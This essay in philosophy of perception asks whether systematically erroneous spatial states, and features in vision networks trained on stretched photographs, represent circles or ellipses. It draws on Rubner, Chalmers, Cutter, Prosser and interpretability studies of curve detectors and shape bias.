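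For the same reason, the definition does not automatically cover the stretched network, even if its feature refers to circles. With a stretch factor of 1.25, round plates tilted back by 37 degrees also activate the feature. Suppose circles make up 10% of all the outlines in the training photographs and 15% of those that activate the feature. Circles are then positively correlated with the feature, so the feature is not a reliable misperception, however many dishes it misrepresents. A clear case requires training photographs that show everything face-on, which the rest of this discussion assumes.

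Mendelovici doubts that persistent spatial illusions are good examples of what she has in mind, because spatial perception is generally accurate, whereas the whole system of colour experience is wrong if there are no colours. Rubner calls this a verbal dispute. That seems fair, because a theory of content must specify what each spatial state represents, whatever we call its errors.

### Why the angle of 33 degrees is a problem

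In the experiments, angles of 30 degrees produce the state that represents an angle as 33 degrees, and angles of 33 degrees produce the state that represents 36. Rubner asks how existing theories could explain why the first state represents 33 degrees when angles of 33 degrees do not cause it.

Fodor's theory requires a law by which, other things being equal, showing someone an angle of 33 degrees causes the state. The experiments are the best candidates for cases where other things are equal, because healthy people were looking at plain figures. Even there, angles of 33 degrees did not produce the state, so we have no reason to believe in the law.

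According to informational teleosemantics, the state must have the function of carrying information about angles of 33 degrees. It could have this function without ever performing it, but we would need some reason to think it has it at all. Rubner rejects the obvious suggestion that the state responded to angles of 33 degrees in our ancestors and the environment has since changed, because this conflicts with a leading explanation of the errors. That explanation depends on human vision having had time to absorb the regularities of an environment that stayed much the same.

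The philosopher Susanna Schellenberg bases content on perceptual capacities. On her theory, as Rubner presents it, we perceive an angle as 33 degrees by using a capacity whose function is to single out angles of 33 degrees and discriminate them from other things. If the experiments are right, this capacity never performs that function, even in good conditions, so it is hard to see why we should attribute the function to it. People may not even have the capacity. Schellenberg says that someone has it only if they would be in a position to single out such an angle when they were awake, the light was good and their senses could gain information about it. A visual system that always gets these angles wrong may not meet that last requirement.

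Artiga thinks that a theory like Millikan's can do better, and uses the example of the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle looks smaller among large circles than among small ones. He argues that the mechanism that represents size exists because it is usually right, and that the illusion is a by-product. Rubner objects that Millikan's theory assigns a content to a state according to what the state's consumers needed, and does not explain how a by-product gets a content. Artiga's reply is also less plausible for angles, because the mechanism that represents them seems to get nearly all of them slightly wrong.

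### Rubner's repair

Rubner does not conclude that these theories are false. Each of them can survive, on this proposal, if a state need only correlate with something close to what it represents. Two values are close if they differ by no more than a margin of error m:

|v₁ − v₂| ≤ m.

On the amended version of informational teleosemantics, a state R represents a thing as F, relative to a property G, if

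1. R has the function of carrying information about things that approximate F;
2. R is correlated with things that are G, where F and G are magnitudes of the same type, such as two aspect ratios, and their values differ by no more than the margin; and
3. something explains why Gs are correlated with states that represent F.

When F and G are the same, the amended theory reduces to the original. The margin comes from experiments. For angles it is 3 degrees, the largest error in the data. For aspect ratio Rubner sets it at about 0.15, because people seem to misjudge ratios through a tendency to misjudge lengths according to their orientation, an effect that reaches about 15%. The state that represents circles is correlated with ellipses of ratio 0.87, which differs from a circle's ratio of 1 by 0.13 and so falls within the margin. Rubner adds that a state could plausibly have the function of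 tracking things approximately, because approximate values are good enough for finding our way around and guiding our actions.

Catherine Howe and Dale Purves's work on the geometry of ordinary scenes explains the mismatch. Lines that run away from us along the ground appear roughly vertical and shortened in the retinal image. A vertical line in the image therefore tends to come from a longer physical line than a horizontal one of the same length does. If the visual system estimates the usual source of each line, it will overestimate heights, so an ellipse slightly wider than it is tall will look round. Rubner says, roughly, that a circle is the most likely cause of the image that an ellipse of ratio 0.87 produces.

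This is hard to reconcile with Rubner's own definition. If circles are the most likely cause of that image, then the state it produces makes the presence of a circle more likely, so the state is not a reliable misperception. If we consider only objects seen face-on, a circle is no longer the likely cause, because a circle seen face-on produces a round image. Rubner might reply that all kinds of scenes shaped the state and that it is wrong only when the object faces us. But then it is an ordinary illusion, right in the conditions that gave it its function and wrong in special ones, and the original theories can already allow for such illusions.

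A critic might also object that the explanation mentions inference, which only states with content can do. Rubner answers that the brain could infer through physical states that cause one another in the pattern Bayes' theorem requires. The theorem gives the probability of each possible cause of an image from how common the cause is and how likely it is to produce that image. The statistics of the environment could determine the probabilities. But we would still have to explain what makes one of those physical states represent the probability of a circle and another the probability of an ellipse, which is close to the question we started with.

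### Applying the margin to stretched networks

If a network is trained with a stretch factor of 1.15, the ellipses that reach it as round patterns have a ratio of 1/1.15, or about 0.87, the same as in the human experiments. They differ from a circle by 0.13, so on the amended theory the feature for round patterns could refer to circles and be wrong about every ellipse in training. With a stretch factor of 1.25, the ellipses have a ratio of 0.8 and differ from a circle by 0.2, so the theory does not support the claim that the feature refers to circles. For a stretch factor k, the boundary is where 1 − 1/k = 0.15, which gives a k of about 1.18.

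Nothing special happens to the network at 1.18, however. The boundary also falls in a different place for each feature. In the network with a stretch factor of 1.25, the feature for patterns of ratio 0.7 normally responds to ellipses of ratio 0.56, a difference of only 0.14. So this feature could be a reliable misperception while the feature for round patterns could not, even though the same stretch produced both.

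Part of the trouble is that the margin is a difference, while stretching multiplies. Rubner considers a similar objection about angles. A margin of 3 degrees suggests, misleadingly, that the state representing 30 degrees is correlated with every angle from 27 to 33. Rubner's answer is to replace the margin with a curve fitted to each kind of error. For an angle x, the error is roughly

y = 3 sin(2x + 0.6 sin 2x),

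which gives an overestimate of 3 degrees at 30 degrees, no error at a right angle and an underestimate of 3 degrees at 150.

We could try to write a similar formula for a network. If its features represent each object as having the ratio of its image, the error for an object of ratio a is (k − 1)a. If they represent their normal causes, the error is zero. We could choose between these formulas only if we already knew what the features represent.

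Even with a stretch factor of 1.15, the margin does not explain why the feature should refer to circles in particular. An ellipse of ratio 0.87 is within 0.15 of every ratio from 0.72 to 1.02, so if the feature's function is to track things that approximate F, F could be any of those shapes. The explanation of the mismatch would have to single out the circle. For people, Rubner's explanation does this because a circle is the most likely cause of the image. But in the face-on training photographs, the most likely cause of a round pattern is an ellipse of ratio 0.87, so the same kind of explanation singles out the ellipse. The researcher's stretching explains why ellipses produced round patterns in the grid, but not why a feature that responds to round patterns would represent circles in the world.

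More generally, an ellipse of ratio 0.87 itself meets all three conditions, with F and G the same. The conditions are supposed to be sufficient, so the feature represents ellipses of ratio 0.87, whatever else it represents. The same reasoning applies to the human state that supposedly represents circles. Rubner gives two replies to the objection that the conditions cover only errors that are nearly right. One is that actual cases are what matter, and that colours may need a separate theory. In the other, Rubner considers making the conditions necessary as well as sufficient, but this would not exclude the ellipse. Excluding it requires a further condition that sometimes rules out a state's normal cause, and Rubner does not provide one.

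It is also unclear whether a margin based on human errors should apply to a network. Rubner's method uses the largest error the system makes as the margin. If the feature refers to circles, a stretch factor of 1.25 gives an error of 0.2, so the margin becomes 0.2 and the circle is close enough again. By this method, the margin would be large enough for any stretch. If we keep the human figure of 0.15, we need a reason why a fact about human judgements of length should determine what a classifier represents.

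A better margin might come from the network's task. A researcher could gradually change the outlines of dishes and see when the labels start to get worse. If the network still labelled dishes correctly at all ratios between 0.8 and 0.94, the margin would be 0.07. This method requires no assumption about content, but the margin would probably exclude the circle, because the network must distinguish the shapes of dishes and hoops to label them correctly.

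The circle answer is much easier to defend if the network is trained on ordinary photographs and only then shown stretched ones. According to Neander's theory, the feature for round patterns then refers to circles, and it is wrong about every ellipse of ratio 0.87 that the stretch makes round. The network is like Artiga's toad, and no repair is necessary. If training continues on the stretched photographs, however, the feature will come to refer to the ellipses, which is the instability that Mendelovici described.

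### Whether the theories should give way

Some philosophers draw the opposite lesson from the human errors. Christopher Hill argues that if experience represented the lasting shapes and sizes of objects, it would constantly be wrong about them, which our best theories of content do not allow. He concludes that experience represents only how things appear from a particular viewpoint.

Green disagrees in *Hill on perceptual relativity and perceptual error*. If vision scientists explain and predict what people do by saying that they represent lasting shapes, Green thinks we have grounds to believe that they do, even before anyone knows how their perceptual states get that content, and philosophers should revise their theories to fit. Green also argues that Hill's proposal doesn't remove the errors, because people make systematically wrong judgements about lasting shapes too, and a theory of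 content has to cover judgements as well.

Green's argument supports Rubner's project for people, but it does not yet support the circle answer for networks, because no comparable body of explanations depends on a classifier's features representing circles that were never there. Interpretability researchers do say what features represent, but their usual way of labelling them fits "wide ellipse" as well as "circle".

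Green also points out that some properties of shape survive stretching. A stretched circle is no longer a circle, but a stretched triangle is still a triangle, and a closed outline stays closed. People are much better at judging the properties that survive. In an experiment by Flip Phillips and colleagues, participants who looked at an undulating surface did badly at marking its nearest and farthest points, which stretching can move, but were highly accurate at marking its ridges and valleys, which stretching leaves in place.

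The outline feature fires for round patterns and not for other ellipses. Supposing that it represents only that something is elliptical would not explain this, even though both the dish and the hoop are elliptical. This kind of interpretation works better for a feature that detects triangles of any proportions, because no stretch factor could make it wrong about them.

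## The view that a spatial feature refers by its role, not its cause

Rubner's amended theory lacks a condition that would sometimes stop a state from referring to its normal cause. A role view might supply one. It holds that a spatial state gets its content from its part in inference, action and further processing. For example, someone who sees an outline as circular expects it to look the same after a quarter turn and expects a round lid to cover it. These expectations are true of circles and false of ellipses, so they link the state to circles even if slightly flattened ellipses usually produce it.

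Much of the argument for such views relies on thought experiments about people who have the same inner workings as we do but live among differently shaped objects.

### El Greco World

Susan Hurley introduced El Greco World in 1998, and Thompson used it in *The spatial content of experience* (2010) to examine what spatial experiences represent. Everything on this world, including people, is twice as long in one fixed direction as its counterpart on Earth. Suppose the direction is vertical and Max, on Earth, is looking at a square window. His counterpart, Twin Max, is looking at a window twice as tall as it is wide. Twin Max's brain works just as Max's does, and Twin Max says, "That's square."

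Objects on El Greco World also move by different laws. A square tile on Earth keeps its shape as it turns. Its counterpart on El Greco World starts as an upright rectangle, and its long sides shrink and its short sides grow until, at 45 degrees, all four are equal. After a quarter turn it is an upright rectangle again, but the sides that were long are now short. Twin Max's ruler likewise changes length as it turns, so he always measures four equal sides. Chalmers, in *Three Puzzles About Spatial Experience*, points out that this is coherent, since a stretched film of our world would show the same events.

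Thompson argues that Twin Max's experience is accurate. Chalmers agrees, but admits that many people are tempted to say that Twin Max is seeing a rectangle as a square. To persuade them, he turns to a case that the actual laws of physics allow. According to special relativity, an object that moves past us at speed v is shorter in its direction of travel, by our measurements, than it is at rest:

L = L₀√(1 − v²/c²),

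where L₀ is its length at rest and c is the speed of light. At 0.87 times the speed of light, L is about half of L₀. Chalmers imagines a duplicate of the Earth passing ours at that speed. Albert, at our North Pole, sees a square. Twin Albert sees something that he calls a square and that we would measure as a 2:1 rectangle. But by Twin Albert's measurements, Albert is the one looking at a rectangle. Neither set of measurements has priority, so it would be arbitrary to say that only one of them sees accurately. Albert presumably does, so both do.

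An opponent could say that both experiences represent the same property, namely being square when measured at rest. Chalmers replies that this isn't what we mean by "square". Physicists say that a fast-moving stick contracts, even though its length at rest is unchanged.

El Greco World has no such symmetry between the two observers, so Chalmers adds an absolute state of rest, which most physicists see little reason to believe in. He supposes the duplicate planet is at rest while the Earth is moving at 0.87 times the speed of light. By the absolute standard, Albert is now looking at a rectangle. Chalmers thinks we still would not call Albert's experience an illusion, because if we learned that our own planet was moving like this, we would distinguish absolute squareness from ordinary squareness and say we had meant the ordinary kind. He thinks the same reasoning applies to Twin Max. This is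 plausible for the word "square", since a community can decide how to go on using a word, but it is less obvious for vision, where nobody makes such a decision.

### Spatial functionalism

Chalmers calls the resulting view spatial functionalism. On this view, squareness is whatever property normally causes the kind of experience we have when we see squares. According to the rival view, spatial primitivism, we grasp squareness itself in such experiences, so any experience of the same kind, on any world, represents the same shape. Primitivists would say that Max is right and Twin Max is wrong. Functionalists would say that both are right, because the same kind of experience represents squares for Max and 2:1 rectangles for Twin Max.

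Chalmers makes the same case for left and right. He considers a newborn fitted with lenses that swap left and right, and with devices that do the same for the other senses and for the signals to the muscles. Chalmers thinks this person would not live under a lifelong illusion. If rewiring could have that effect, evolution might have rewired all of us at some point, just as the image on the retina is already upside down, and we could not be sure which side is really our left. He also argues from physics that there is no intrinsic leftness for us to experience, since most philosophers of physics hold that a mirror-reversed copy of our universe would be the same universe under another description.

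The result is similar for size. *The Phenomenal Representation of Size* quotes Poincaré's story in which everything grows a thousandfold overnight, including a sleeper's bed and body, and the sleeper wakes up and notices nothing.

The argument from physics is less straightforward for shape. Chalmers accepts that squares and rectangles would differ intrinsically in a Newtonian universe. He relies on relativity to deny that our universe contains the shapes we seem to grasp directly. In *Spatial Experience and Special Relativity*, Brian Cutter argues that such shapes do exist in a relativistic world.

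In this form, functionalism is about the role of the property, which is to cause a certain experience, and not yet about the role of the experience. If we apply it to the network trained with a stretch factor of 1.25, with the feature's activation in place of the experience, we get much the same result as from Neander's theory. The distance problem also returns, because the round pattern in the pixel grid is a normal cause too. Mendelovici and Rubner want to allow that a state could be wrong about its normal cause every time, and this view rules that out. But Chalmers leaves open that picking out spatial properties may take a more complicated relation than normal causation.

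In *A Puzzle About the Experience of Left and Right*, Cutter examines what we must give up if we accept functionalism about experience. Mirror Earth is an exact mirror image of Earth, so when a flash appears on the left of your screen, one appears on the right of your twin's. Four claims seem true but cannot all be true: you and your twin have the same kind of experience, neither of you sees more accurately than the other, your experience is accurate, and any experience just like yours is accurate only if there is a flash on the left. Cutter defends the first by arguing that a left hand and a right hand do not differ in themselves, since one could turn into the other in four-dimensional space, just as a "d" becomes a "b" when lifted off the page and flipped over. Cutter concludes that one of two popular ideas is false, so either what an experience is like can vary independently of what it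 represents, or the spatial properties we seem to see are illusory or depend on our minds. Chalmers gives up the fourth claim. He also doubts that experiences of left and right differ in kind, apart from their associations and the like, and Cutter finds this incredible. The fourth claim is easy to give up for a network's features, because nobody starts out sure that the same activation must represent the same thing in every network.

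Prosser (2011), in *Affordances and Phenomenal Character in Spatial Perception*, gives more weight to action. An affordance is a relation between a perceiver and an object that depends on what each can do to the other. A suitcase can be heavy for me and not for you, though its mass is the same. Prosser imagines two people who are alike except that one is ten times the size of the other. When they look at the same tree from the same place, it fills the same angle in their fields of view, but it looks small and near to the larger person and large and far away to the smaller one. Prosser explains this by proposing that experience represents affordances, such as being a short walk away. On El Greco World, tall ovals offer the inhabitants what circles offer us, so they look to the inhabitants the way circles look to us. When perception and action do not fit together, as when someone in image-flipping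 glasses reaches to the wrong side, the perceiver is wrong. Prosser is sympathetic to Millikan's idea that the use of a state determines its content, and says that, on this kind of view, use "trumps" causal history.

### Whether experience has a geometry of its own

Some philosophers think that visual experience represents space by sharing its structure, as a scale model does. On this view, the ratio between two experienced distances represents the same ratio between the real distances. If this is right, Twin Max's experience cannot represent what functionalists suppose it does. Twin Max sees the height and width of the window as equal, but the height is twice the width. He also sees its two upright sides as equal, and they are. His experience of equality goes with a ratio of 2 in the first case and 1 in the second, so it does not track any single ratio. Either it represents nothing, or it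 represents equality and is often wrong. Either way, Twin Max is worse off than Max, so the two are not equally good perceivers whose experiences have different contents.

A functionalist can reply that the experience does track something. For a line that extends x metres horizontally and y metres vertically, by our measurements, let

ℓ = √(x² + (y/2)²).

Any two lines that look equally long to Twin Max have the same ℓ, whatever their directions. A ruler on El Greco World keeps the same ℓ as it turns, while its length in our metres changes, so a physicist there would find ℓ natural and our metres artificial. This is a reply to the critic who may object that ℓ is artificial and that a state should represent something more natural.

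This reply seems right, but it depends on the altered laws of motion. If the windows and tiles were stretched but everything still moved as it does on Earth, a turning ruler would keep its length in our metres, and Twin Max would often be wrong about which lines were equal.

### Errors under normal conditions

Green and Rabin (2019), in *Use Your Illusion*, draw on findings from vision science to argue against spatial functionalism. The experiments Rubner cites show the conflict. If healthy people in good light see ellipses of ratio 0.87 as circles, then such ellipses are the normal cause of the experience of a circle. By the functionalist's definition, the experience represents a ratio of 0.87 and is accurate. But vision scientists count it as an error, and the definition would count every stable error of this kind as accurate.

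A functionalist could reply that the conditions were not normal, since plain figures on a blank background are unusual things to look at, or that the error is not in perception. Both replies depend on what a closer examination of the experiments shows.

Chalmers mentions another possibility, which is that we should match the whole system of spatial experiences with the whole system of properties that cause them, rather than match each experience with its own normal cause. This would allow an occasional lasting mismatch between an experience and its normal cause.

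Chalmers does not say what would make one overall match better than another, but the role of the experiences could. Suppose someone sees an ellipse of ratio 0.87 as a circle, gives it a quarter turn, and is surprised that it now looks clearly taller than it is wide, with a ratio of 1/0.87, or about 1.15. The surprise makes sense if the first experience represented a circle, but not if it represented a ratio of 0.87, because a wide ellipse should become a tall one when turned. For people, then, a state's role can rule out its normal cause, which is the condition Rubner needed.

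It is uncertain how far this applies. Chalmers allows only for occasional mismatches, whereas people seem to get nearly every angle slightly wrong. A system of contents with small errors almost everywhere can still be the best match, but only if the person's other expectations and actions conflict with the normal causes often enough to outweigh those errors.

A state may also not have a single role. Prosser discusses experiments on the Ebbinghaus illusion in which people said that one of two equal circles looked larger but opened their fingers by the same amount to grasp either. Some researchers concluded that the brain has separate visual pathways for conscious perception and for guiding action. If so, one state had the role of a correct estimate of size and another had the role of an incorrect one. Later experiments have challenged the result, and *reexamining the psychophysical evidence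 for the two visual streams* (2024) describes the wider claim, that illusions affect action less than perception, as under sharp attack.

### A classifier and a gripper

The position of the network trained on stretched photographs differs from Twin Max's because the researcher stretches the pictures but not the objects. Turning the oval dish so that its long side is upright changes its ratio from 0.8 to 1.25 in the world, and from 1 to about 1.56 in the pixel grid. A wheel keeps a ratio of 1.25 in the grid however far it turns. A system that had to predict the next frame of a stretched video would therefore have to use the feature for tall ellipses of ratio 1.25 as we use the experience of a circle, and the feature for round patterns as we use the experience of a wide ellipse. If a feature refers by its role, the feature for round patterns in such a system would refer to wide ellipses, and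 would misrepresent the unstretched hoop.

A classifier uses its outline features only to choose a label. It does not predict frames, move or touch anything. Suppose that f(r) is the ratio in the world that the feature for image ratio r represents. We could set f(r) = r/1.25, so that the feature for round patterns represents ellipses of ratio 0.8, or f(r) = r, so that it represents circles. Since the labels do not specify ratios, the network's use of its features fits both equally well. The feature for tall ellipses leads to the label "wheel", and wheels are round, but this favors f(r) = r/1.25 only if the label already refers to wheels. The training photographs connect the label to wheels, so this argument also depends on causes. For a plain classifier, the role view by itself supports the fourth answer, that the feature refers to no definite shape.

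Now suppose the researcher keeps the network but replaces its last layers with ones that control a gripper. The gripper has one finger above the object and one below, and has no sense of touch. The new layers use the object's width and its outline feature to set the distance between the fingers in centimetres. The stretch does not affect the width. The researcher trains these layers on real objects while the camera still stretches every image. For an oval dish 30 cm wide and 24 cm tall, the feature for round patterns fires, and the layers learn to set the fingers 24 cm apart.

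The researcher then removes the stretch and puts a hoop 30 cm across in front of the camera. The same feature fires, and the fingers close toward 24 cm and bend the hoop or jam against it. The gripper has treated a ratio of 1 as 0.8, and we can measure the error in centimetres. On Prosser's view, misperception consists in this kind of mismatch between perception and action. The feature refers to wide ellipses and misrepresents the hoop, and this time the conclusion does not depend on what the labels mean.

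The result depends on the controller. Suppose an engineer who doesn't know about the stretch writes the rule for the fingers by hand, treating the ratio in the image as the object's real ratio. When the feature for round patterns fires for an object 30 cm wide, the fingers move to 30 cm apart. They fail to grip any 24 cm dish with the stretch on, but they hold the hoop with it off. The system uses the feature as if it represents circles, so the role view favours the third answer, on which the feature was wrong about every dish. Millikan's theory does not clearly give this result, because with the stretch on the controller has never had a success that could determine the content. Prosser's might, depending on what counts as the normal use of a state, which he does not try to specify.

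For a third change, suppose the engineer adds a mechanical linkage that moves the fingers to 0.8 times the distance the controller sets. The hand-written rule then works for every dish. This case resembles that of the baby whose muscle signals are reversed along with its vision. The features and the controller are the same as before, but the feature for round patterns now has the role of representing wide ellipses. As on Neander's theory, nobody could discover the content by examining the network alone. But the missing facts are about how the gripper works now, which a researcher can test, rather than how somebody made the photographs.

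Using the feature to guide a gripper is not enough to make it refer to the shape an object keeps when it tilts. With the stretch on, the feature for round patterns also fires for a round plate tilted back by 37 degrees. If the plate is 30 cm across, its top edge is only 24 cm higher than its bottom edge, so fingers deep enough to reach both edges will succeed at 24 cm. The gripper trained on stretched images therefore succeeds with both the plate and the dish. Its success depends on an object's height as seen from the camera, not on its lasting shape. For the feature to refer to that shape, the system would have to use it for a task that requires treating the dish and the plate differently, such as fitting a lid.

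## Whether vision networks have shape features at all

The argument so far depends on the network having a feature that responds to an outline, and a researcher has to find such a feature before testing what it refers to. A network could instead label serving dishes by the sheen of their glaze, or by short pieces of curved edge that dishes share with hats and ponds. A unit that responds to glaze refers to glaze, if it refers to anything. A unit that responds to a short curved edge might refer to curved edges, but the same edge could belong to a circle or an ellipse, so the unit cannot misrepresent one as the other.

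### Curve detectors

The best evidence for shape features comes from InceptionV1, a 2014 network that sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. One of its early layers contains ten units that respond to curves. Each responds most strongly to a curve facing a particular direction, such as the top of an arch, and less strongly the further the curve turns from that direction.

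In 2020, interpretability researchers generated images that made one of these units fire as strongly as possible. The results were always curves, even when they rewarded the procedure for variety. One researcher sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing the activations, and the photographs that activated the unit most strongly reliably had a matching curve. The researchers also drew artificial curves to vary one property at a time. A simple drawing could raise a unit's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. The units responded to curves over a wide range of radii, and changes of colour, brightness and texture made little difference. Angles produced weaker responses, which grew as the researchers rounded off the corner.

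The units are imperfect detectors. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations, and the ten units left some curve orientations uncovered. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) looked for the missing detectors with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Some of these directions were curve features that filled the gaps. The autoencoder also split a puzzling unit that responded to curves in two very different orientations into one feature for each, although a weaker double feature remained. Gorton describes this as a very early report that offers examples rather than a systematic survey.

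Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replaced single directions with small blocks of directions. A block's overall activity shows whether a curve is present, and the position within the block shows which curve it is. They found that the curve units all read from one continuous family of curve activations, which a single block can capture. The ten units are then something like ten points in this family. This suggests asking what the family as a whole refers to, much as Chalmers proposed matching a whole system of experiences with a whole system of properties.

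A curve detector is still a long way from a circle detector. Suppose we stretch a wheel of radius r to 1.25 times its height. Its top now bends as sharply as the top of a circle of radius 0.8r, and its sides bend as gently as those of a circle of radius 1.56r. Units that cover a small part of the image and accept a wide range of radii will respond to both, much as they would to an unstretched wheel. But the stretch does change the slope of the edge in between. If an edge slopes at an angle θ to the horizontal, its new slope θ′ is given by

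tan θ′ = 1.25 tan θ,

so a slope of 45 degrees becomes about 51. A curve feature therefore raises a smaller version of the original question, which is whether it refers to the curve's slope in the world or in the image.

One unit in a later layer of InceptionV1 comes closer to the original. It responds to upward-facing curves, but the photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans from an angle. The researchers thought it was better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions, though they admitted that this was a judgement call. A cup's circular rim appears as an ellipse when seen from an angle, so they chose between the object's shape and the image pattern by looking at what normally activates the unit.

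### Local contours without global shape

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each of its early units responds to a small window of the image. Such a network may detect curves well and still have no feature for the outline they form. The psychologist Nicholas Baker and his colleagues concluded this from experiments on earlier convolutional networks.

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, filled 40 silhouettes with the texture of some other object, for example a teapot with the surface of a golf ball. The network VGG-19 chose the silhouette's label first for only 5 of them. On average it ranked the correct shape 209th out of 1,000 categories, although it did much better with manufactured objects than with animals. In a later experiment they rearranged the parts of silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly.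 Human accuracy fell to 28%, but the networks kept giving the same labels. Adding a jagged edge to silhouettes ruined the networks' performance but gave people no trouble.

In *Local features and global shape information in object classification*, Baker, Lu and colleagues next took AlexNet, an early and influential network already trained on photographs, and retrained it on 16,000 images to tell outlined circles from outlined squares. Its error rate fell to 1.7% when they retrained only the last layer and to 1.0% when they retrained every layer. They then showed it eight new figures, which were circles made of little corners and squares made of little half-circles. It classified only two of the eight by their overall shape. Both were small circles, whose corners were probably too fine for the network to detect.

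Corners alone were enough to tell the two classes apart, so the network may never have needed the overall shape. The psychologists therefore retrained it on circles and squares made of straight edges, squiggles, clouds and stars, so that the small elements no longer indicated the class. It then classified six of the eight figures by their overall shape. But when the psychologists scattered the pieces of the four figures on which it had changed its answer, so that no circle or square remained, it gave the same answers with the same confidence. They also placed short lines at random angles along circles and squares. The network's accuracy on these figures was 59.3%, mainly because it called almost everything a circle.

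Baker and colleagues infer that the retraining increased the weight of coarser detectors, which smooth over small details and respond to longer pieces of the contour. To check this, they drew a circle with fewer and larger corners, and the network classified it as a square with 84.6% confidence.

If the feature in the stretched network works like this, it refers to neither circles nor ellipses. *Human shape representations are not an emergent property* (2023) draws a similar contrast. It argues that people notice changes in the relations between parts because they build representations of distal objects from their retinal images, and that learning to classify objects is not enough to produce such representations. However, these results come from particular networks trained in particular ways, and Baker and colleagues allow that a different architecture or training regime might produce a different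 result.

### Shape information that classifications do not use

A network's activations may also contain more information about shape than its labels show. Baker and colleagues call this the latency problem, in which a network registers shape but gives it little weight when something else predicts the label better.

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Hermann, Chen and Kornblith tested networks on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a knife with an elephant's skin. They measured each network's shape bias, the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, had a shape bias of 19.5%. They then varied the training photographs by distorting their colours, blurring them, adding noise and cropping them less severely.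 With stronger distortions and longer training, the shape bias rose to 62.2%, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell somewhat.

They also trained simple readouts to recover the shape or the texture from a network's activations. The readout recovered the correct shape for 77.9% of images from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and for 66.2% from a late layer of ResNet-50, compared with about 6% for guessing. The networks' own labels matched the shape for only 19.3% and 16.3% of images, respectively. The comparison is not quite fair, because the readouts were trained on images of this kind and the networks were not, but the activations plainly contained more shape information than the networks used to label the images.

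How their method crops photographs matters for any experiment that stretches them. In standard training, the program cuts a random rectangle from each photograph, with a width-to-height ratio between 0.75 and 1.33, and resizes it to a square. Ordinary networks therefore already train on photographs stretched by varying amounts, which may teach them to ignore aspect ratio. If a researcher added a fixed stretch of 1.25, the total stretch would range from about 0.94 to 1.67, and some photographs would end up with their true proportions. The network in the worked example therefore needs crops of a fixed ratio.

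The contrast between shape and texture was also too simple. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one kind of information at a time instead of setting two against each other. A conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, and 83% when they cut each image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the squares. With a 6-by-6 grid, which also destroys local shape, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. The network therefore relied mostly on local shape, which agrees with the experiments on circles and squares. A more modern training procedure raised the 28% to 62% for the same architecture.

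### Newer models

Shuffling tests show how much a network's accuracy falls without shape, but not whether it can recognise an object by the arrangement of its parts alone. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They generated pairs of pictures, each pair made from the same 16 square pieces, which might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. A model scores a point only if it identifies both animals. With nine animals to choose from, guessing succeeds about once in 81 pairs. They call the percentage of pairs a model gets right its Configural Shape Score, and measured it for 86 models.

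| Model | How it learned | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33, which responds only to small regions | labelled photographs | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | labelled photographs | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | labelled photographs | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | photographs without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | photographs with captions | 77.8% |

The last three are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and can combine information from any two of them, however far apart. This design alone does not guarantee a high score, as ViT-B/16's low score shows. Training on images in painterly styles, a common way to raise shape bias, hardly changed the score. When Doshi and colleagues allowed each patch in DINOv2's middle layers to draw only on patches within one or two steps, the score dropped sharply, but blocking those near neighbours instead had little effect. So some current models do respond to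 arrangement, through long-range connections. This is good evidence against the claim that networks have only local features, but it does not show that these models register proportions, since a wolf stretched to 1.25 times its height is still easily recognisable as a wolf.

Other recent work finds a large gap between networks and people. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (Cutler, Baumel and colleagues, 2026) used images of 100 digital models of objects, seen from 12 directions and covered with the textures of other objects. Five networks identified the shape in 35% of the images on average when only the outline was visible, and in about 45% when the images included shading. For people, the figures were 87% and 92%. Shading helped people only with unusual views, such as an elephant from behind, while it helped the networks more with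 familiar views. Cutler and colleagues conclude that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional structure, and that networks treat it as one more surface pattern.

But retraining only the last layer of the best network, a vision transformer, raised its accuracy on shaded images from 62% to over 95%. The earlier layers had not changed, so this is another case of the latency problem. However, the test images showed the same 100 objects as the training images, so part of the improvement may come from familiarity with those objects.

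The training task seems to matter too. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) tested VGGT, a transformer that learns to predict depth and camera position from several pictures of one scene. Given two views of one object and one view of another, it had to pick the odd one out. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect performance scores 100, VGGT scored 83.0 and people scored 78.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. DINOv2-Large, which supplies VGGT's first stage, scored 28.5, though by a different measure of similarity. Training a model to predict depth rewards it for distinguishing an oval dish from a round plate tilted back by 37 degrees, which training it only to classify images may not do.

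### Features fit for a test of reference

Curve features are the safest choice for a first experiment. A researcher could train InceptionV1 from scratch on stretched photographs, extract its curve features with a sparse autoencoder or a block of directions, and map their responses with drawn curves in many colours and textures. The stretch changes slopes by about 6 degrees at most, which is small for units that still respond to curves facing 20 or 30 degrees away from their preferred direction. The continuous family that Fel and colleagues describe should therefore be more useful than any single unit. The researcher would also have to know how a network's responses vary with orientation for other reasons.

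The dish and the hoop require a feature for aspect ratio, and none of these studies found a unit tuned to it. A readout would have to show that the network encodes aspect ratio at all. The researcher could train the readout to recover the ratio from the network's activations on ellipses of many ratios, then test it on ellipses with new sizes and textures.

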